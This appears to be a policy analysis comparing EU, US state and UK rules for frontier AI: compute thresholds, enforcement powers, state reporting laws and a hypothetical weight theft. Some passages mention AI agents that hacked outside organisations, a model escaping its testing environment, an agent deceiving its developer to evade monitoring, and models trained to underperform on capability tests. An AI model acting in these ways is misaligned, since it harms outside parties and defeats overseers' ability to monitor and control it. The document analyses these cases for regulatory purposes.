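That is a five-millionth of the EU threshold, or a little over an hour on one H100 chip at 50% utilisation, which no cloud provider would notice. But a popular chatbot would pass any fixed compute total by answering millions of people's harmless questions, such as ones about recipes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

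The same paper notes that performance often plateaus as inference compute increases, so a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual amount might not benefit from most of it. But it also reproduces results in which performance had not plateaued after a 10,000-fold increase. In practice, how much inference a model can use depends on who controls it. A company that sells access can cap the computation for each request and investigate unusual ones. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can decide how long the model runs. A regulator can require developers to test models with generous inference budgets, but if a model is below the compute threshold, the regulator needs some other reason to order the test.

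### Small models trained on large ones

Distillation lets a small model gain capabilities from a larger model that someone else trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models can produce comparable capabilities with far less compute, perhaps entirely below the regulatory thresholds. The EU's counting rules allow this because they exclude the compute used to train the original model.

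One defence of those rules is that the parent model has usually crossed the threshold already, so if its developer tested it properly, the regulator has a fair idea of what a distilled copy might do. But the copy may not inherit the parent's safeguards. Even if a company keeps its weights secret, refuses dangerous requests and watches for misuse, another developer can train on its model's answers and publish the resulting weights without those protections. The parent may also come from a country whose regulator shares no information.

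Counting the parent model's compute would catch such copies, but it would also catch too many other models. A hobbyist's small model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would fall into the highest class. A rule could require a minimum share of training data to have come from the parent, but large models' outputs are so widespread online that many developers could not say how much of their data came from them. It makes more sense to let a regulator apply the rules to a distilled model when tests show that it is unusually capable.

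### Totals that developers keep private

Outside estimates of training compute can be far off, as the previous section showed. This matters less for enforcement than for research, because only the regulator needs the figure. A law can require developers to report it in confidence, and a cloud provider can check it.

That check fails when a developer is its own provider. For example, SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, owns Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. No outside provider keeps separate records there, so a regulator would have to inspect the company's logs or compare its claims with its chip purchases and power use.

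Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their compute totals private. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Publishing compute totals alongside them would also reveal how efficiently OpenAI trains its models. Confidential reporting is a more realistic demand, although it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the regulator has missed any companies.

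### Hooker's critique, Newsom's veto and the reply

Sara Hooker discussed several of these problems in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

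Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a similar case that September in his message vetoing SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the laws that contain thresholds and misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold is only a first filter, to be followed by further tests. Newsom's record fits this view. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure but attaches lighter duties, mostly about transparency.

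The argument that compute thresholds are only a first filter is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers can drop the precautions after filing some papers and running some tests. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, such as R1 or a strong distilled model. These models never reach the testing stage, so even good tests can't correct the filter's mistake. Any law with a compute threshold therefore needs another way to cover them.

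### Other ways to decide who is covered

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, advises lawmakers not to use training compute alone, although it may still be the most attractive cost-based measure. The main candidates to supplement it differ in what they measure and who can check them.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
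|---|---|---|---|
| Designation by a regulator | Whatever evidence the law lets the regulator weigh | The regulator, if it can demand information | Withhold evidence, or contest the decision until the model is obsolete |
| Capability threshold | Performance on tests of dangerous abilities | Evaluators with full access to the model | Choose weak tests, or train the model to underperform |
| Pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts unseen text | Evaluators with the base model and a secret sample of text | Raise the loss artificially, or rely more on reinforcement learning |
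| Revenue or research spending | The size of the company | Auditors and tax authorities | Put the laboratory in a separate company, or relabel costs |
| Training cost | The price of the training run | Auditors and cloud providers | Charge itself a low price for its own chips |
| Moving compute line | Size relative to the largest training run | Only someone who has every leading developer's records | Conceal the largest run, or time its own around an update |

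*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) ranks **capability** as a better proxy for risk than compute, and as easier to evaluate than risk itself, for which estimates are still too unreliable to settle a decision. It suggests deciding how much risk is tolerable, then estimating which capabilities would exceed that level and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. But a regulator can test capability only after at least part of the training, which is too late to require security during the run. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in wording can alter a model's test results, and that a company may choose its tests strategically. Capability thresholds therefore work better as a second stage, or as grounds for designating a particular model, than as the first filter.

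**Pretraining loss** is the newest candidate. Pachocki proposes it as a measure that developers could compare and use as a basis for shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each company would commit not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses, but it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. Mowshowitz notes that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between companies. Loss can also be faked, since, as Ivanov points out, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity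 but could still be extremely capable. At present, a regulator could use loss to track one company's progress, but not to set a common threshold for all companies.

Heim and Koessler consider a related measure, "effective compute", which accounts for better methods as well as more operations. They recommend against using it in regulation for now, because nobody agrees on which performance measure should define it.

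**Entity-based regulation** covers a company instead of a model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this approach, saying that rules written for models missed the first reasoning systems, even though these were plainly at the frontier. It adds that "the model" may stop being a clear unit if developers learn to update weights continually, because there would be no finished training run to measure. A revenue threshold would be easy to audit but would miss a well-funded laboratory with no product. The California report warns that company-wide figures could bring in a large firm from another industry that is only trying out AI. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, provided that the law counts parent companies and subsidiaries together.

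**Training cost** is a possible compromise between the two, but it has some of the problems of both. According to Epoch AI, a dollar's worth of AI chips delivers about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a fixed cost threshold buys ten times as much compute after 5.8 years, so the threshold rises in FLOP terms while better methods call for lowering it. The California report also notes that costs other than compute are hard to compare between developers. A threshold shared by the US, UK and EU would also have to account for three currencies.

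**A moving threshold** avoids covering ever more models. Heim and Koessler mention one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. On the figures in the previous section, the largest was Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵. But it would rise with frontier training compute, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If training methods also became three times as efficient over the next year, a model just below next year's threshold would match one trained today with 15 times the compute of the current threshold. The rule would keep covering the leading developers but exempt those further behind, however dangerous their models had become. Developers would also find it hard to plan, since a rival's unannounced training run could change their legal position.

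### A text that three legal systems could share

The most workable combination is a fixed compute threshold with a common method of counting, a power to designate models below it, and capability tests that determine any heavier duties. All three governments could use the same wording for these parts, because no part depends on a currency, a tax system or a particular regulator. Revenue tests could remain in national law as relief for small companies. The EU already has a version of the first two parts, the American states have the threshold, and Britain has none of the three parts in statute.

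The common text has to include the rule for counting compute, and that rule should count compute used for reinforcement learning and for privately generated training data. Otherwise the same threshold would cover different models in different jurisdictions. The shared criteria for designation could include results on agreed tests, performance with large amounts of inference, distillation from a covered model and the number of users. Under the EU's existing criteria, a model with 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high market impact. This criterion would catch widely used models even if they had not been tested.

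10²⁵ is the better starting point of the two figures now in law, if crossing it triggers only notification, security for the weights and initial tests. Regulators could process 165 notifications by the end of 2028 without much trouble. They could not evaluate that many models in depth, but they would not need to if the initial tests worked. Developers would resist 10²⁵ much harder if it also triggered the full European duties.

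Regulators then have to keep the threshold current. At r = 3, a threshold reviewed once a year lags by a factor of three, and one reviewed every two years lags by a factor of nine. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing it at least every couple of months, though not necessarily changing it each time. The AI Office, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could carry out the reviews together and recommend a threshold, but none of them could impose it on the others. The European Commission would adopt it by delegated act. In Britain, Parliament would have to pass a frontier AI law that let a minister change the threshold by regulation.

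The United States is the difficult case. Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, but that duty ended when the order was revoked. Congress could give the Secretary the same task by statute, which would survive a change of president, but it would also have to decide what to do about the thresholds in state law. If it left those unchanged, a joint recommendation could change the federal threshold while California and New York still used 10²⁶.

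## What developers must do under EU, US and UK rules

A hypothetical American company with annual revenue of $10 billion releases a model in February 2027. Training the model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every compute threshold now in law. The company sells access online in the EU, Britain and the United States and keeps the weights on its own servers. The European Commission can demand the most from this company and impose the largest fines. California, New York and Illinois demand less. The US federal government and the British government have no frontier AI statute to enforce, though the US government has shown that it can block a model anyway.

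### The European duties

The company has to start dealing with the European Commission well before the release. It must notify the Commission that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP and, because it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, lists this appointment among the preparations the AI Office now expects.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

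The AI Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The Code of Practice provides that detail, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare. A company can decline to sign, but must then show the AI Office another way of meeting the same duties.

The Code's safety and security chapter deals with systemic-risk models. As CSIS describes it, a signatory writes a safety framework, sets out which levels of risk it considers acceptable, assesses the model and adds safeguards if the assessment shows they are needed. It publishes the framework but may leave out commercially sensitive parts. Like the American laws, the Code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

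Outside testing was one of the most disputed parts of the Code. The Act lets a company evaluate its own model, but the Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act. Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The invented company would struggle to use the first exception because its model is its most capable yet. Whether it could use the second would depend partly on how thoroughly it had searched for experts.

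### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but it still prefers to start with talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission plans to use its formal powers where these talks are not enough.

The mildest formal step is a request for information. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing one is an offence that can bring a fine by itself. The Office can also order access to the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), this can include the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off logs that would record what the inspectors did. It may also appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to AI developers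 over at least the previous 12 months.

If the Office finds a problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk. In serious cases, it can make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for this company means $300 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

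In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act. This power would therefore be harder to use against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

The first requests went out in August and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. They came a few weeks after security incidents at several large AI laboratories. By October the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

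Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the inquiry concerned AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It also raised the legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. If it doesn't, the company's European duties are weakest during testing, when it knows least about what its model can do.

### Three state laws with one core

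California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). CSIS gives a date one year too late. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and that the changes brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

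Much of the wording is the same in all three. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company of this size to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of any material change, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

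The company must also publish a transparency report by release day. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, the supported languages and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document developers usually publish alongside a model.

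The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state laws are therefore clearer than the AI Act about risks that arise before a model goes on sale. But if an agent broke into another company's network during testing and injured nobody, the break-in might not count as a reportable incident. It would count if, for example, the agent had materially increased catastrophic risk and had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

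Each of the three laws requires the company to follow a framework that it writes itself, but none sets a level of safety that the model must reach. Because the company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to write a vague one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes some way towards preventing this by requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them.

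| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
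| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

To register in New York, a developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It must also provide three contacts and pay a share of the New York office's running costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The office can also write new reporting rules, so developers' duties in the state may grow without another vote in the legislature.

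The fines are small for a company of this size. A $1 million fine equals less than an hour of its revenue, whereas the maximum European fine equals about 11 days. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. The laws probably depend more on publicity than on fines, since they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and journalists and rivals can check a published framework.

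### Illinois's audit

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE contained a similar duty, which the state dropped after fierce opposition. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed.

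Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may restrict note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

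The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to test the model, so a company whose own rules are weak could pass by following them. The audit could still matter outside Illinois, because the ten topics are almost the same as California's. If a company uses one framework for both states, the auditor would in effect be checking its Californian promises too.

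Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the audit duty begins a year after the rest of the law. Under an earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly, failing to commission an audit carries the same maximum fine as failing to report an incident.

### What Washington asks for and what it can block

No federal frontier AI law requires the company to test its model, publish a framework or report an incident. The June 2026 executive order invites companies to give the government access before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) puts this access period at up to 30 days and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The company could also sign a testing agreement with CAISI. It could legally refuse either. The commitments that companies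 signed at the White House in September 2026 are also voluntary.

The June export-control action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable makes this freedom look less secure. A company that sells access online usually knows its customers' payment details but not their citizenship, so it can't easily bar non-US citizens without also cutting off many Americans. According to Lawfare, the ban forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

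A company that has watched this happen has a strong reason to offer early access, whatever the order's wording. It might offer access even without a threat, since officials who already know a model may be less likely to panic about it. But the company can't look up which test result would lead to a ban, how long a ban would last or how to get one lifted. The EU's formal powers are broader, but they come with procedures, deadlines and a right to reply.

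The action also affects Europe. The hypothetical company could meet all of the AI Office's requirements and still have to cut off its European customers because of a US government decision. An agreement to align safety rules would not prevent this unless it also covered export controls.

### The attempt to override state law

The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would replace state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. CSIS traces this effort through three documents. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state rules interfere with its work. The executive order of December 2025 created the task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined further limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026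 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national framework that would pre-empt existing and future state laws.

None of these documents repeals a state law. Withholding money can put pressure on a legislature, and a lawsuit succeeds only if a judge agrees. The company therefore has to comply with all three state laws until a court or Congress intervenes. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The second exception could matter to a company that sells its models to the government.

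The content of a federal law would matter more to the company than pre-emption itself. CSIS argues that the states have tested different approaches and that the moderate laws could serve as a blueprint. If Congress copied SB 53, the company would fill in fewer forms but keep most of its duties. If Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, the AI Act would be the only one of these regimes to impose substantial legal duties on frontier developers. American negotiators would then have no domestic safety statute to offer in exchange for European concessions.

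### Britain's testing by agreement

Britain has no frontier AI law, so the company has no frontier AI filings to make there. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 (the King's Speech) did not propose such a law. General laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. The AI Security Institute may ask to test the model, and the company would probably agree in order to get expert scrutiny and good relations with the government.

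But the company can decide which version to hand over and when. If the Institute found a serious danger a week before release, it could warn the company and ministers, but it could not fine the company or order a delay. The EU has counterparts to all three powers that the parliamentary committee found missing in Britain. The ministers' October proposal would give Britain one of the three, access to models, if Parliament accepts it.

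### Agreement on methods, disagreement on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks. Six are US state bills: SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, the vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the Code of Practice's safety chapter, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require or commit developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. All except Anthropic's also include security measures, such as protecting model weights.

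This agreement is real, but the number nine makes it look broader than it is. Only three of the nine are enacted laws, and Illinois's is modelled substantially on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins. CSIS describes a "coevolution" rather than a simple export of EU rules, with the same experts, campaign groups and companies taking part on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before working on the European Code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both the Code and the California report on frontier AI. Largely the same companies lobbied on both sides, so the shared content, which CSIS calls the "minimum common denominator" among stakeholders, is partly what those companies would accept.

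The frameworks differ in who and what they cover. SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers, an approach the EU never seriously considered. EU law covers smaller models, because its compute threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models below it. The frameworks differ most in the risks and harms they cover.

In California, New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

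The condition about human oversight excludes many cases. If a criminal gang closely directs a model through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage, the attack meets the damage threshold but falls outside the second category because people supervised the model. The company's state-law framework does not have to address that risk. The European Code covers cyberattacks without requiring that many deaths or that much damage.

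The states' figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion define the risks that a developer must plan for. CSIS contrasts them with the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which covers the events that a developer must report. One person's death or serious harm qualifies, as does a grave breach of cybersecurity, a violation of fundamental rights, major damage to property or the environment, or severe and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The closer match in state law is the "critical safety incident", for which a single injury can be enough. If a frontier model escaped control and injured one person, its developer would have to report the incident in all three states.

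### One theft of model weights

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 the company discovers that hackers have copied the model's weights. So far nobody has been hurt.

CSIS lists four reporting deadlines in the European Code: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft best fits the serious cybersecurity breach category, so a signatory would have to report it to the AI Office by Saturday 6 March.

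In California, New York and Illinois, the company does not have to report the theft, because their definitions cover unauthorised access to, or removal of, a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". CSIS's summary omits this condition and gives Illinois's deadline as 15 days, although the enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

All three states also have an emergency rule, which requires a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule does not fill the gap, because a theft that has not yet injured anyone is not a critical safety incident, no matter how dangerous the thieves are.

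Suppose the thieves then use the model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies on Saturday 20 March. The company learns the same day that its stolen model was involved.

| Where | Theft discovered on 1 March, nobody hurt | Death linked to the theft on 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | 6 March | 30 March for the death |
| New York | No report | 23 March |
| Illinois | No report | 23 March |
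| California | No report | 4 April |
| US federal government | No frontier AI duty | No frontier AI duty |
| UK | No frontier AI duty | No frontier AI duty |

If the attack still threatens other patients, all three state laws also require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority by 21 March. The company might dispute whether the death resulted from the theft, particularly if the hospital's own security was poor. California's reporting period starts when the incident is discovered. In New York and Illinois, the company has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its investigators to finish.

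During the nineteen days between the theft and the death, an American company whose model weights were stolen therefore has to tell the EU, but not the US federal government or any state. It would probably call the FBI anyway, because it would want the thieves caught. But a company worried about its share price or an upcoming stock sale might prefer to wait, and no US frontier AI law would prohibit the delay.

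California's whistleblower rules define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. The rules protect staff who manage the risk of such incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These staff can take their concern to the Attorney General or a federal authority even when the company has nothing to report.

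## Arguments for and against common rules

If hackers steal a model's weights, the developer may have to report the theft to EU authorities but not to any US authority. Supporters of common rules consider such mismatches wasteful or dangerous, while opponents reply that shared rules could easily be worse than separate ones. The evidence on both sides is uneven. Researchers have counted delayed releases fairly carefully, but there is little data on what frontier developers spend on compliance, and some familiar claims have no evidence behind them.

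### What duplicate duties cost

The same few developers are covered by every regime, so they may have to repeat the same work for each one without making anyone safer. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said it would still prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations".

*SCITUS* (2026), a Canadian paper, comes closest to measuring the burden of differing rules. It collected data from 15 organisations, ten of them public bodies, that had to follow several jurisdictions' AI rules. These organisations wrote three to five sets of documents for each system, and 60–70% of the content overlapped. They also missed 15% of the requirements on average, partly because the documents were inconsistent. Duplicate paperwork may therefore make compliance worse as well as more expensive. But these organisations are not frontier developers, and the paper uses the figures to promote its own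 unified framework.

For frontier developers, there are only estimates of the work compliance requires. The US Commerce Department expected the quarterly reports required under Biden's 2023 order to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 qualified. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that industry groups called this far too low. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several language models to estimate the hours needed to comply with a draft of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

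The estimates are weak evidence because they are language models' guesses about a draft that New York later softened. But even the highest, 2,810 hours, would cost only $281,000 at $100 an hour, roughly the lawyer's wage in a Californian study that Rinehart cites. The hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 15 minutes.

The larger European cost estimates don't cover the rules for general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate, made before the draft AI Act had such rules, that the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. It adds that the Code of Practice gives no cost for frontier developers, saying only that the work "merits significant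 investment of time and resources". Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

Companies can also reuse some of their compliance work. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, but much of it should also serve in New York and Illinois because it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. For the EU, Anthropic would also have to address large-scale manipulation. Bowen and Lölfing argue in *Patchwork vs Framework* that no single compliance process can satisfy both the EU and the US, mainly because the EU requires a formal assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale and the American states do not. This argument applies less to frontier models, which need no such assessment in the EU.

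The paperwork is therefore cheap for a company of this size. Testing probably costs more, but a second round is also more likely to make people safer, because another team may find a danger that the first missed. Repeating an identical test for another regulator is harder to defend, especially if qualified evaluators are scarce.

### Harm that crosses borders

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give three reasons for preferring international agreements to domestic rules. Harms from AI cross borders, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and checking compliance requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global.

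The first premise is sound, since anyone with an internet connection can use a stolen model to attack a hospital in another country. Cross-border harm is a reason for adequate rules wherever frontier developers work, and for governments to warn each other quickly, but it does not mean every country needs the same law. If thieves take a model from a Californian company and use it against a British hospital, better security in California would have protected the patients. An identical British law would have added little unless it also gave Britain power over the Californian company.

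### Whether companies go where rules are lightest

A company can respond to a strict law by releasing its models late in that market, or not at all. The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation.

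Most of the delays caused by regulation came from data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. A shared frontier safety law would therefore have prevented few of these delays. The data end before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, so they can't show how companies will respond to those powers.

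Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. Governments could adopt the same safety rules and still get different results if their regulators applied them differently.

The delays also had modest effects. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, although European developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the start. GovAI found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that arrived late in either market, and it suggests that American national security controls may now be the greater barrier.

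The companies' motives for slowing launches are disputed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected companies of trying to undermine the rules, while the companies said they were being prudent. GovAI relied on public sources to identify the causes of delays, so it could not fully settle the question.

Evidence that companies move their training or research is much weaker. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed measure to create a commission overseeing frontier developers, and said it was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment decisions in response. Moving a training run would not help a company avoid the AI Act if it still sold the model in Europe. Keeping the model in-house might not help either. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover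 models that companies never release.

The AI Act explains little of Europe's weakness in AI. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* points out that many of the Act's provisions had not yet taken effect, and attributes that weakness to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, and shortages of talent, computing power and data.

### Competition between governments, and influence for small ones

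Scholefield and colleagues argue that competition discourages caution, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Some events fit their claim. The Trump administration justifies deregulation by citing the race with China, and the European Commission wants to "radically lighten the regulatory load" partly for the sake of competitiveness. But companies would lobby for lighter rules even without foreign rivals, and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI despite federal pressure. Illinois adopted the strictest duty of the three, perhaps because none of the leading developers is based there and it had the least to lose.

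An agreement between the US, UK and EU would also not include China, so it would do little about the rivalry that the US government cites most often.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends that Britain follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. It notes that a country with few frontier developers has less reason to fear regulating them, because users of AI may capture most of its economic value. It also says the Trump administration may treat foreign rules on American models as overreach. Britain might find it easier to resist American pressure if it acts alongside the EU.

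The claim that adopting the European duties would give Britain more influence is so far unsupported. Companies would probably comply, because they already do so for the EU, but Britain would still have no vote on the next version of the rules. The AI Security Institute's testing expertise may be a better source of influence, since other governments can use its findings whatever their laws require.

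### A common rule may be a weak one

The American state laws show how a shared text can lose its stronger provisions. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was being passed. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and narrowed some types of critical safety incident to those that cause harm.

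New York then moved its RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. Rinehart describes a June 2025 draft of RAISE with fines of 5% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, which came to at least $5 million and $15 million for the models it covered. The final law has fines of $1 million and $3 million. According to CSIS, New York also dropped a duty not to deploy models that pose too much risk. CSIS suggests there was a "lock-in effect", in which other legislatures quickly moved towards the lighter version of SB 53 once it existed.

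A common rule based on what companies already do would also set a low standard. CSIS cites a rating by the organisation SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

Still, a common rule does not have to weaken protection. That depends largely on whether governments may add to it. Illinois, for example, took most of California's text and added an audit. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to CSIS, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says it would also require independent assessment of large models, which California does not.

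### Early mistakes, experiments and different values

A mistake in one law can also spread to others. The narrowing of SB 53's incident definitions probably explains why none of the three states requires a report of stolen weights until someone is hurt. If the UK and EU had adopted that definition too, no regulator would receive an early warning of a theft.

Correcting such a mistake takes time even within one jurisdiction. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes a study that calls the EU's AI rules a "rigidity trap" because they took years to negotiate and are difficult to change. The AI Omnibus, best known for postponing some deadlines, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Slaughter and May (2026) wrote in September that many of the issues most important to AI providers were still unclear, so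 a country that copied the Act now would also copy those uncertainties.

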